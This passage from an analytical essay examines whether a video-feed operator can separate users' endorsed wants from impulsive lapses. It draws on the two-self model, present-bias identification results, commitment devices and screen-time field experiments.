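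Theorem 4.2 describes when he can trust it. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item, the content that maximizes session length is nearly the best for the user. More precisely, let *p* never exceed α, and let *v* always be within β of some typical value v₀. Then choosing content by session length costs the user at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

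Suppose the best content gives her ten-item sessions and a utility of 50, the typical item is worth 6, α is 0.05, and β is 0.1. She then loses at most about 2.3. If α were 0.9, the second term of the bound alone would be about 55, and the theorem would guarantee her nothing.

This formalizes the host's confidence about salad. The operator needs a similar belief about everything on his feed, but α and β describe moreishness and value, which he can't observe.

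### Telling User A from User B

The obvious way to find out what each user wants is to ask. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems, argues that a system designed to respect users' second-order preferences, in Frankfurt's sense, could hardly avoid asking them what they want it to recommend. With the two-self model, we can work out what their answers would look like.

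Suppose the operator surveys users after their sessions and plots their satisfaction against the number of items they watched. Kleinberg and colleagues show in Theorem 5.1 that the direction of the curve depends mainly on whether *p* or *q* is larger. If *q* is larger, satisfaction rises with session length, at least once sessions are long enough. If *p* is larger, satisfaction eventually falls. If they are equal, on average only half of the extra items belong to the part of the session the user wanted, so satisfaction rises only if *v* is more than twice *W*.

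Their formula gives these values for Users A and B:

| Items in the session | User A's average utility | User B's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| 11 | 47.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 92.5 | −6.5 |

User A has unusually long sessions mostly because she wanted more that evening, and each extra item eventually adds nearly 5 to her satisfaction. User B has them mostly because she couldn't stop, and each extra item eventually lowers her satisfaction by nearly 1, so that it peaks at four items and becomes negative at fourteen. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that an operator who sees this rise and fall should conclude that the content is valuable but also very moreish, and might help users limit their time.

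The theorem assumes that a survey answer is a possibly noisy estimate of the user's utility for that session. Random noise does little harm because it averages out over many answers, but an error that grows with session length is more serious. The utility in the table subtracts what the user gave up by staying, so she has to account for that when she answers. If User B rated her sessions by how entertaining they were, her ratings could keep rising with length, like User A's. If User A felt guilty about any long session, her ratings could fall. The operator would then mistake each user for the other, so he needs some reason to trust their answers.

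He could also ask users how much they had wanted to view. User A would say ten items and User B would say two, which would reveal *p* more directly. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) asked something similar in *Before You Scroll Again*, a week-long study of 21 people, most of them undergraduates. After each of 1,445 social media sessions, participants rated their regret and whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. Regret had a correlation of only 0.20 with session length, but 0.48 with the gap between intended and actual time. When they put both into one statistical model, the effect of length fell by half, from 0.36 to 0.18, and the effect of the gap barely changed.

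We would expect roughly this result if real users include both As and Bs. The evidence is weakened, though, because participants reported the gap and the regret in the same survey, and someone who was annoyed with herself could easily have exaggerated both. Minimizing unwanted time is also a poor goal. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a user who never opens the app has none, and User A would give up a utility of 49 to avoid one unwanted item.

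Some behavior outside the ordinary session would also separate the two users, if the operator knew how to interpret it. Suppose he inserts a break after the fifth item, and the break always puts the reflective self in charge. Of the sessions that would otherwise have continued, 89 percent of User A's would still continue, but only 5 percent of User B's. In practice, though, users may leave at a break, as they may when autoplay is removed, even if they wanted to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can't draw such conclusions from the data alone and must rely on intuition about how a feature affects *p*, *q* and *v*.

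Return visits have a similar problem. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta assume that people keep returning to a platform that is useful to them. In their model, each session raises the chance of another visit through two effects, one that is strong at first but fades quickly and one that lasts longer. They prove that, under certain conditions, the times of a user's visits are enough to identify both effects and the kinds of content that produce each. In simulations, they recovered the correct values and used them to recommend content with much higher utility.

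Agarwal and colleagues' proof requires the two effects to fade at different rates, but it doesn't determine which one is utility. They assume that the slower-fading effect belongs to the reflective self, because users get bored with content that is merely moreish. This is plausible for clickbait but much less so for a habit that lasts for years, and they leave long-term addiction out of their model. If a compulsion kept bringing a user back for months, this method would count it as utility. A useful site that she needed only once, such as one that explained how to fix her boiler, would get very little credit.

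### Which self counts

All these calculations treat the reflective self's utility as the person's utility. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption on a conference poster: "We think of System 2 as the agent's true preferences." In the paper, they acknowledge that one could instead describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences.

In the model, each item also has a value to the user's impulsive self, and the item pulls her onward when that value is positive. The utility formula leaves this value out. Suppose someone thinks it should count, and that an item watched on impulse is worth 6 to the user, the same as one she wanted on reflection. Each of User B's nine extra items would then add 5 to her utility instead of subtracting 1, and both users would have a utility of 55. Neither would have any lapses, although *p*, *q* and every recorded session would be unchanged.

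## Assuming a particular form of bias

An operator who can't tell wants from errors from behavior alone may assume in advance how people err. Present bias is an obvious candidate, since it has a simple formula and most people recognize it in themselves. If the operator knew a viewer's beta, he could infer from her choices what the options are worth to her.

The late video shows why this is hard. The viewer with a beta of 0.7 watches because she discounts tomorrow's tiredness from 8 to 5.6, which is less than tonight's pleasure of 6. Another viewer has no present bias and makes the same click because the tiredness really is only 5.6 for her. Judged with beta set to 1, the video is worth −2 to the biased viewer, so her click is a lapse, and 0.4 to the unbiased one, so her click reflects an endorsed want.

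Offering other videos doesn't help tell the two viewers apart. Among videos that cause the same tiredness, both watch those that give more than 5.6 of pleasure and skip the rest. The operator can measure this cutoff exactly, but it is the product of beta and the cost, so he can't find either one without knowing the other. A beta of 0.5 and a cost of 11.2, for example, would fit just as well.

### Building the bias into the model

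Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early attempt to estimate a person's wants and biases together in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. One of their motivating cases was a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still be wrong about what he values. They built a form of present bias into their model of how people plan, along with false beliefs and random noise, and calculated which combinations of wants, beliefs and biases best explained a person's actions.

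In their main example, Alice walks toward a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store that she passes just before reaching it. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she preferred the cafe from a distance and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who has similar preferences but does foresee it, takes a longer route that avoids the store. In another example, a person picks donuts on two occasions out of three, and the model still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. A model without present bias infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise.

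The probability of 0.59 depends on the model's assumptions about noise, and it rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy behavior less likely at the outset. They also asked people to explain the routes, and people rated temptation the most plausible explanation. This is some evidence that the model's inferences match people's, but it can't show that either are right, because people make assumptions too.

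The model also learned a lot from Alice's route, which showed where she was heading before she was tempted. A user who searches for a lecture and ends up watching clips leaves similar evidence of what she first intended, although she may just have changed her mind. There is no such evidence when someone opens the app and starts scrolling.

### Tasks with a deadline

Economists have often tried to measure present bias from procrastination, since people who finish a task at the last minute seem to be putting it off. Heidhues and Strack examined how much an observer can learn this way if he correctly assumes the form of the bias but doesn't know how burdensome the task is.

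Their assumptions favor the observer. Each day, the payoff from doing the task is a fresh random draw from the same distribution. The person knows the distribution and sees that day's draw, while the observer knows neither. But he does know the exact probability that she does the task on each day if she hasn't already done it, as if he had watched her in the same situation infinitely many times.

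Waiting can be sensible. Someone who puts off a tax return may be avoiding an unpleasant job, or she may be busy today and expect an easier day tomorrow. The two can look the same. Suppose, in an example that isn't from the paper, that two people each have two days to do a chore and must do it on the second day if they haven't done it on the first.

- The biased person has a beta of 0.7. On any day the chore costs her 2, 5 or 11, with equal probability. The average is 6, which she counts as 4.2 when it is a day away. On the first day she therefore does the chore only if it costs 2.
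- The unbiased person faces a cost of 2 on a third of days and 8 on the rest. The average is again 6. She also does the chore on the first day only if it costs 2.

Both people finish on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. The unbiased person never makes a mistake. When the chore costs the biased person 5, she puts it off even though it will cost her 6 on average the next day, so half of her delays are lapses.

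Heidhues and Strack prove that this happens in general. In their model, the probability of doing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's beta, so a rising probability is not a sign of present bias. They prove in Theorem 2 that such a pattern fits every beta for sophisticated people, with any delta up to 1 and any penalty for missing the deadline. Theorem 3 is nearly the same result for fully naive people. Their proofs don't cover people who foresee only part of their bias.

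The proofs construct payoffs that match the observed probabilities. Each day the person has a cutoff, the value she puts on waiting, and she does the task if that day's payoff is better. The cutoff falls as the deadline gets closer, because she has fewer chances left of an easy day. The proofs put just enough of the payoffs between one day's cutoff and the next to produce the observed rise in probability. Changing beta moves the cutoffs, but Heidhues and Strack can always move the payoffs to compensate.

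Going to bed is a task of roughly this kind. A user who has to be asleep by one can close the app at any time before then, and may become more likely to do so as one o'clock approaches. If the payoff from stopping varies at random from clip to clip, this pattern is consistent with every value of beta. If the payoff also changes systematically during the night, the operator knows even less than the observer in the theorem.

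### How much the assumed costs matter

Such coincidences can occur with ordinary payoffs, as an example from Heidhues and Strack shows. A person has ten days to pay a parking fine and loses another $5 if she doesn't. The nuisance of paying varies from day to day according to a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities that are usually small and occasionally large. In one version she is unbiased and the median nuisance is about $2.72. In the other she has a beta of 0.7, the median is $1, and the nuisance varies more. The probability of paying differs between the two versions by less than one percentage point in every period. In both, it is just over 50 percent in the final period, so a rush at the deadline doesn't reveal the bias. Heidhues and Strack also report that other economists found the same problem in data from New York City, where very different values of beta could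 explain when people paid their parking tickets.

In practice, researchers get an estimate by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of payoffs. Another of Heidhues and Strack's examples shows how this can go wrong. An unbiased person has five days to do a task, and each day's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If she hasn't done the task by the fifth day, she has to do it then. On the fourth day, waiting is worth 0 on average, so she does the task if it pays more than 0, which happens half the time. On the third, waiting is worth 0.25, because she can turn down a bad payoff on the fourth, so the probability that she does the task falls to 37.5 percent. On the first day, it is about 26 percent.

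Now suppose an analyst sees these probabilities exactly and knows that delta is 1. He also knows the mean and variance of the payoffs, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. The true beta is 1, but he estimates about 0.82 if he assumes a normal distribution, 0.76 if he assumes a logistic one, and 0.57 if he assumes an extreme-value one. Across the cases that Heidhues and Strack tried, the estimate ranged from 0.561 to 0.819. The normal distribution fits so closely that he would not detect the error with a realistic amount of data.

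These differences are large for the late video. The operator knows only that beta times the cost is 5.6. If beta is 0.561, the cost is about 10 and the video is worth −4. If beta is 0.819, the cost is about 6.8 and the video is worth −0.8. If beta is 1, its true value, the video is worth 0.4 and the operator would have no reason to discourage her from watching.

More information about the person can help. Heidhues and Strack consider an observer who also learns what waiting is worth to her each day, for example by finding out how much she would pay for someone else to take over the task. If she is waiting for an easier day, her payoffs must vary a lot, and the value of waiting should fall quickly as the remaining days run out. That value should change more slowly if she is waiting because of present bias. In Theorem 4, they derive inequalities that the observer can use to check any pair of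 beta and delta, assuming the person is sophisticated and her utility is linear in money.

One such price isn't enough to tell whether a person is biased. In the chore example, the biased person would pay up to 4.2 on the first day to be rid of the second day's chore, and the unbiased person would pay up to 6. But an unbiased person whose chore costs 2 on a third of days and 5.3 on the rest would also pay up to 4.2, and she would finish on the first day as often as the biased person. Heidhues and Strack find that with five days of prices in their uniform example, every beta from 0.82 to 1.28 fits, even if the observer knows delta. With twenty days, he can estimate beta closely if he knows delta, but otherwise he can't rule out 0.84.

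A feed operator has no such prices. The operator could ask users each night how much they would want to be paid to stop, but would need many answers from each user, and users might not take the question seriously.

### Changing the future but not the present

Economists can also separate beta from the costs by finding something that changes a person's future payoffs but not her present ones. The assumption that it doesn't affect her present payoffs is called an *exclusion restriction*. If her choice changes, she must be responding to the change in her future payoffs, and the size of her response shows how much weight she gives them.

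Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a draft that went online in 2025, worked out what this method can achieve for sophisticated people. They first prove that without such a restriction, every combination of beta and delta fits the choices perfectly with some set of utilities. They then compare two situations in which an action has the same present payoff. One period before the end, the comparison gives

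difference in log-odds of the action = β × δ × difference in expected future value

The observer can work out the future value on the right from what people do in the last period, when there is no future left to discount. To do this, he must assume how random their choices are and fix the payoff of one option, usually at zero. He can then solve the equation for β × δ. To separate the two factors, he needs at least three periods, because a payoff two periods away is weighted by β × δ² rather than β × δ.

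Abbring and colleagues apply their method to margarine purchases. The pleasure of buying one brand today shouldn't depend on the price of another. But today's prices help predict next week's, and a shopper who gets used to a brand will care what it and its rivals cost later. Rival prices can therefore affect the future value of today's purchase without affecting its immediate value. Abbring and colleagues withheld their estimates of present bias because the data are proprietary.

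Abbring and colleagues prove that, outside some special cases, two exclusion restrictions leave only a finite number of possible pairs of beta and delta. In practice, an observer may still learn little about beta. They ran a hundred simulations, each of a million people with a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 0.5. The estimates of the product were fairly close to the true 0.4, but the separate estimates were spread along the curve of pairs whose product is 0.4, which includes a beta of 0.5 with a delta of 0.8. They think the method works poorly because it makes little direct use of preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias.

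Under stronger assumptions, Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that choices determine a single beta and a single delta. The proof requires that people are sophisticated, the horizon is finite, each action is worth the same in every period, and some pairs of actions are equally enjoyable. For a video feed, constant action values would mean that a clip is as welcome at the end of the session as at the start. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-self model, lapses happen because clips are not equally welcome throughout the session.

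A feed operator could look for an exclusion restriction in users' calendars. An early meeting makes a late night more harmful but shouldn't make a clip less funny, though someone who dreads the meeting may want distraction more than usual. Suppose the meeting raises the harm of tiredness from 8 to 12 for the viewer with a beta of 0.7. She behaves as if the harm had risen by 2.8, exactly as an unbiased viewer would if it had really risen by 2.8. With margarine, the future payoffs come from later purchases, which are in the same data. The feed's records don't include a tired morning at work, so the operator would have to learn how harmful it is from another source.

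### Learning the bias from known wants

An observer who knows what someone wants in some situations can see how she errs there and correct for the same errors elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this because they thought any specific assumption about bias would probably be wrong. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A machine that assumed present bias instead might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

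Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around small grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were present-biased, shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of them also acted with random noise. A neural network learned how each type planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5 percent of the maximum on average, compared with 67 percent when they assumed that people were perfectly rational and 79.7 percent when they assumed that people were rational apart from noise. But the network was an imperfect model of planning. For people who planned perfectly, acting on the rewards inferred with the network earned 86.9 percent, compared with 98.1 percent with an exact model.

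Another experiment did not use known rewards and instead assumed that people are nearly rational. The network started as a rational planner, then adjusted to fit the behavior, and earned about 86 percent. Without the rational starting point, it earned 2.6 percent. Both versions used the same behavior, so the assumption accounted for nearly all of the success.

Later work has removed most of the technical obstacle. Schwarzer and colleagues developed a method that learns to infer rewards directly from behavior, and it came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person in the same grids. They also prove that with enough data the method approaches the best estimate the behavior allows, as long as people behave the same way when it is used as they did in training. It doesn't matter much how bad the behavior is if different wants lead to different behavior. For example, the method did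 well with a robot arm that always reached toward the mirror image of its goal, because the method could learn to reverse the error.

Users A and B are a harder case because their different wants lead to the same behavior. The best estimate, as Schwarzer and colleagues define it, is an average over all the wants that fit the behavior. Suppose an operator somehow had correct utilities for a training set with equal numbers of As and Bs. For a new user with the same sessions, the method would estimate a utility of 25, halfway between User A's 49 and User B's 1. That estimate would be off by 24 for every user, and more data wouldn't reduce the error.

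The operator would also need sessions in which he knew what people wanted. He could pay volunteers to find certain information on the feed and count how often they got distracted. He would learn something about distraction, but he would have to assume that people err in the same way on their own time late at night as they do in a paid task. Shah and colleagues call a similar assumption in their own work very strong, and they expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task. Even in the paid task he couldn't be sure what the volunteers wanted, since one who stops to watch a clip may have decided that it was worth more to her than the money.

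### Intervening on the user

Experiments can also help if the observer knows enough about how a biased person would react. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly choose among options with unknown success rates and learn from the results. The biased users misperceive the results, which is a different problem from present bias.

Some of these users misperceive outcomes at a fixed rate. If a user mistakes 40 percent of failures for successes, an option that succeeds half the time seems to her to succeed 70 percent of the time. She then makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no one who sees only the choices can tell the two users apart better than chance. In their simulations, classifiers were right 50 percent of the time.

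Other users have confirmation bias, so the more they believe in an option, the more likely they are to disregard its failures. To detect this bias, the observer makes the user's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user hardly notices the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulation, this test reliably separated the two types within 16 rounds when the observer controlled the choices during the test, and within 27 when users chose freely. The same test can be useless for people who misperceive outcomes at a fixed rate. For example, if a user overlooks some of her successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, the observer learns nothing about her bias by forcing failures.

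The test works because the observer already knows what each type of user would do and only has to identify the type. On a real feed, he would have to fill a user's favorite channel with bad clips. If she stayed, she might be ignoring the evidence, or the channel might belong to a friend. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and they think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test also couldn't tell User A from User B, because neither misperceives anything. User B watches the later clips knowing that they are worthless to her.

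A better test for present bias is to have people choose in advance and then choose again when the time comes. A day ahead, the biased viewer would turn down the late video and the unbiased viewer would accept it. But things can change in the meantime. A user who sets a thirty-minute limit at noon and overrides it at eleven that night may have had a bad day or discovered that a new episode is out.

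Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how much this matters for people whose preferences have a single peak, for example a favorite amount of viewing, with other amounts getting worse the further they are from it. If new information can arrive between the two choices, an observer can rule out a time-consistent person only if the later ranking of some pair of options always reverses the earlier one. Such complete reversals are rare in practice. If the user keeps to her limit even on some nights, a time-consistent person who sometimes gets new information could have made the same choices.

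The average size of the revisions isn't enough either. In an appendix example, Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who divides work between two dates and can change the division on the first. They show that her average revision depends on the logarithm of beta plus the average logarithm of the later cost relative to the present one. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the observer again sees only a product, as he did with the late video. They find, however, that he can detect time inconsistency when people's preferences can be "priced out" (roughly, expressed in money).

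Even a clear reversal wouldn't show that the beta formula is right. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) describes a model in which people reverse their choices because their discounting is partly random. An operator who assumed a fixed beta would be estimating a parameter these people don't have.

### The size of beta and the case for correcting it

All of these methods estimate beta, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether a beta below 1 is an error. If the operator learned that the viewer's beta was exactly 0.7, he could conclude that the tiredness lowers her utility by 8, but he would still have to choose between her evaluation of the video tonight and her long-run one. Economists usually treat this kind of inconsistency as a failure of rationality, though the philosophical blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* expresses some doubt about that.

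A steadily impatient viewer, who discounts by 0.7 per day, also watches the same video tonight. An operator who sets beta to 1 and leaves delta alone would respect the impatient viewer's click but call the present-biased viewer's click a lapse.

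## Assuming that people foresee their own lapses

An operator might avoid choosing between a person's impulsive and reflective selves by letting her choose. People often make decisions that affect what they click later, such as whether to join a platform, return the next day, or block apps on their own phones. If the reflective self makes these decisions, the operator can treat them as its judgment of the rest of her behavior. A user who blocks a video feed at noon has apparently judged her late-night viewing to be a lapse, and the operator didn't have to guess her beta.

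This works only if she foresees her lapses, since otherwise she has no reason to guard against them. The block also can't be impulsive, or it would need a label just as a click does. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to blocks as well as clicks, so the operator has to assume both conditions.

### A book and a feed

Gul and Pesendorfer published the best-known model of this kind in 2001. It describes how people rank *menus*, the sets of options from which they will choose later. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) explains the idea with restaurants. Someone who is never tempted has no reason to mind a longer menu. But a dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only broccoli to one that also serves french fries, because at the second she might order the fries or find it a strain to resist them.

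In the model, each option has two numbers. Its *u* is what it is worth to her if she commits to it in advance, and its *v* is how tempting it is. Then

value of a menu = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

When the time comes, she picks the option with the highest u + v. Her utility is the u of that option minus a penalty for self-control, which is the gap in v between that option and the most tempting one on the menu.

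Suppose that for tonight a book has a u of 5 and a v of 0, while a feed has a u of 2 and a v of 4.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Feed only | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 2 |

When both are available, she picks the feed because 6 is more than 5. She could read the book instead, but resisting the feed would subtract 4 and leave her with 1. So in advance she would give up as much as 3 to have the feed removed, although she would choose it if it were there.

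Her click on the feed shows only that its u + v is higher than the book's. Another user might feel no temptation and value the feed at 6 and the book at 5. This second user makes the same click, but she would pay up to 1 to keep the feed. If the model is right, the operator can learn something from a block that he can't learn from the click.

Even so, he can't conclude that she would have lapsed without the block. If the feed's v were 2 instead of 4, she would choose the book, by 5 to 4. Resisting the feed would still make her worse off by 2, so she would pay up to 2 to be rid of it, and her record would contain no lapses.

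In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, only the most tempting item on a menu matters. Dekel and colleagues think this is too restrictive, because two snacks can be harder to resist than one. They describe a dieter who doesn't know whether she will crave salt or sugar. In their example, broccoli alone is worth 3 to her, broccoli with either cake or potato chips is worth 1.5, and all three together are worth 0. The choice of formula affects how to interpret a phone user's failure to block an app. Under the original formula, a user with two equally tempting apps gains nothing by blocking only one, so she may not bother if she can't block both.

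Dekel and colleagues interpret u as the person's own view of what she ought to choose, but they note that this interpretation is not a formal part of the model. They also say that nobody can prove from behavior that a person was tempted, since other motives could lead her to rank menus the same way.

### When nobody asks for a block

Suppose the user with the book and the feed is naive and expects the feed not to tempt her. She predicts that she will read, so she values having both at 5 and wouldn't pay anything for a block. That evening she opens the feed. The operator sees that she could have blocked it, didn't, and then used it. He would see the same behavior from the user who really does value the feed at 6, even though the naive user left it unblocked because she expected to read.

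People who foresee only part of the problem may choose a commitment too weak to stop them. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that offering commitment makes fully sophisticated people better off but may harm partly sophisticated ones. The late video from earlier gives 6 in pleasure tonight and causes 8 in tiredness tomorrow, so a viewer with a beta of 0.7 watches it by a margin of 0.4. Suppose she believes the day before that her beta will be 0.74. She then expects to give in by a margin of only 0.08, so she agrees to a fine of 0.2, payable on the spot, which she thinks will stop her. She watches the video anyway, pays the fine, and ends up with −2.2 in the long run instead of −2. A sophisticated viewer would have insisted on a fine above 0.4.

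Sophisticated people who lapse may also decline to bind themselves. Heidhues and Strack, who showed that the timing of a task can't reveal a person's beta, found that a present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline if the payoff from doing the task is a fresh draw from the same distribution every day.

If a task is always unpleasant, an extra day before the deadline doesn't make a person who foresees her own lapses worse off. She can skip today and face tomorrow the same problem she would have faced today under the shorter deadline, and her later selves will behave as they would have, only a day later. If the task is pleasant, she worries that her later selves will be too eager and take the first mediocre opportunity. An extra day gives the last of them a reason to hold out for a better one, which is what she wants now.

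The two-day chore from the discussion of deadlines shows how this can hide lapses. The chore takes 2, 5 or 11 units of effort on any day, with equal probability, and the biased person does it on the first day only if it takes 2. Her average is 4.67. An unbiased person would also do it on the first day if it took 5, and would average 4.33, so the biased person's lapses add about a third of a unit. But if someone offered her a one-day deadline the day before, she would turn it down, because it would raise her average to 6. She knows she will procrastinate, but being able to wait for an easier day saves her more effort than procrastinating adds.

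A person who foresees her own lapses may want a deadline if the task gets worse with delay. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person with a beta of 0.5 has a task that costs 0.9 today, 1 tomorrow and 1.5 the day after. If the deadline is tomorrow, she waits until then, because tomorrow's cost feels like only 0.5 today. If she has a third day, she will put the task off again tomorrow, because the third day's cost will then feel like 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1 for doing it immediately. Today, she would rather prevent that second delay.

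Economists have used the deadlines students set for themselves to identify people who know they procrastinate. Heidhues and Strack point out that such students must either have some other kind of preferences or expect their costs to change over time. They also note that the method is conservative, since it can miss people who are well aware of their bias. Stopping for the night is only roughly this kind of task, because the clips are enjoyable in the meantime. Still, a user who expects good stopping points to turn up at random has some reason to set her cutoff at one o'clock instead of midnight, even if she knows she will scroll past a few.

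### When somebody does

A user may block an app to save data, to please her partner, or because she thinks a researcher wants her to. She may also block it in a burst of guilt and regret it a few hours later, so that blocking the app was itself the lapse.

In the best test of how much these other motives matter, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019, *Who Chooses Commitment?*) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Someone with no self-control problem has nothing to gain from the condition. But 64 percent accepted it for 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16, which seems to suggest that many people know they need an added incentive to go.

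Carrera and colleagues then offered people $80 on condition that they visit *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, and it is hard to think of a self-control problem that would explain both choices. The researchers found no sign that people had confused the two offers. They think many participants misjudged the value of an unfamiliar contract, and that some may have felt social pressure to say yes.

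Whether people took a contract was also largely unrelated to separate estimates of their present bias and of how well they foresaw it. When the researchers told some members how much people at this gym overestimate their attendance, fewer of them took the contracts to go more. This makes sense if members who expect to miss the target also expect to lose the $80. Carrera and colleagues conclude that the share of people who accept commitment is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share with inconsistent preferences. They estimate that those who accepted the contracts to go more lost about $8 to $19 each on average.

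They recommend another measure. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more than that, she presumably wants the incentive for its effect on her behavior. By this measure, participants valued each extra future visit at $1.78 to $3.00 on average. Small errors in valuation matter less here because they average out, whereas a small error can lead someone to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no offer. But the measure picks up only the problems that people foresee, so a member who foresees none of her lapses would look the same as one who never skips a planned visit.

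### Screen-time limits

The large field experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) report in *Digital Addiction* comes closest to the operator's problem. In spring 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

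Allcott and colleagues assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. In the first, participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In the second, they could set a daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants who reached a limit either had to wait up to 20 minutes for more time or couldn't get any.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day. Use stayed 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the next three, which suggests that these apps are habit-forming. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Although the limits were optional, 89 percent of the group set ones tight enough to have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks. On average, participants in this group were willing to give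 up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues used a model to turn these results into a share of use. As in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people choose as if each hour on the apps were worth more than they thought in advance, and the extra amount is the temptation. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. The limits reduced it by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. At the same rate, a price of $1.09 an hour would produce that reduction, so $1.09 is their estimate of the temptation. People without either treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of their recent use. That converts to $0.27 an hour, so participants seem to have foreseen about three quarters of the temptation.

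Habit then roughly doubles the effect. Giving in today makes people want the apps more next month, so the model predicts that without temptation they would eventually use the apps 48 minutes less per day, a 31 percent drop from the original 153 minutes.

For the 31 percent estimate, Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed all temptation. They call this conservative, because if the limits removed only some of it, the true figure would be higher. But the limits may also have cut off use that people endorsed, such as a conversation that ran long on an unusual evening, and then the estimate would be too high. Under the model, the effect of the limits should also have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. The researchers suggest that people's motivation may have worn off, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

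Allcott and colleagues also interpret the use of limits as evidence that people perceive a self-control problem, an inference that the gym experiment gives reason to doubt. They reply that their participants set and kept limits for twelve weeks, while the gym members accepted or declined an unfamiliar contract once. Unlike at the gym, demand for limits was correlated with other signs of a problem, such as a wish to cut down. The method Carrera and colleagues prefer, which uses people's valuations of the payment scheme, implied even larger perceived problems than the limits did. I think this is a good reply as far as the average participant is concerned.

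The experiment also shows that the operator can infer little from a lack of demand for limits. Only 5 percent of the people who signed up were already using an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them. Nearly nine in ten of the rest set binding limits once someone offered them the feature and walked them through it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, acknowledges that the feature would probably have had less effect without that guidance. It adds that the participants were not representative of American adults and that the data were collected before short videos came to dominate many feeds. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since.

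Ordinary screen-time limits are weaker evidence. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools for self-control, describes a limit as the present self's way of enforcing its wishes on a future self it doesn't trust, but notes that iPhone users can easily ignore theirs. A user gives up almost nothing by setting a limit she can dismiss with one tap, so setting it shows little. When she dismisses it, she may be lapsing, or she may be using the flexibility she wanted when she chose a weak limit.

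Even if 31 percent is right, it is an average, and an operator labeling clicks needs estimates for individual users. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The researchers estimated this spread from how tight people's limits were, so a fully naive participant who saw no need for a limit would count as having hardly any temptation. Even if a participant's limit removed 40 minutes, the operator wouldn't know which 40 minutes of an unrestricted day were lapses.

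### Joining and coming back

Most users never block anything, but all of them decide whether to open the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self makes that decision, so when User B opens the app, she must expect to be better off for it, if only barely. If she were naive and didn't foresee her own lapses, she might open it even if doing so left her worse off.

Agarwal and colleagues, who separate fast-fading from lasting causes of return visits, model a user's rate of visits at any moment as a base rate plus a contribution from every past session:

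a₁ × f × e^(−f × time since the session) + a₂ × s × e^(−s × time since the session)

Here a₁ is the expected number of extra visits that the session triggers through the fast effect, which fades at rate f, and a₂ is the expected number it triggers through the slow effect, which fades at rate s. In the main simulations f is 4 and s is 1, so after one unit of time less than 2 percent of the fast effect remains, compared with 37 percent of the slow one. Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user saw, and the method recommends the content with the highest a₂, which represents utility.

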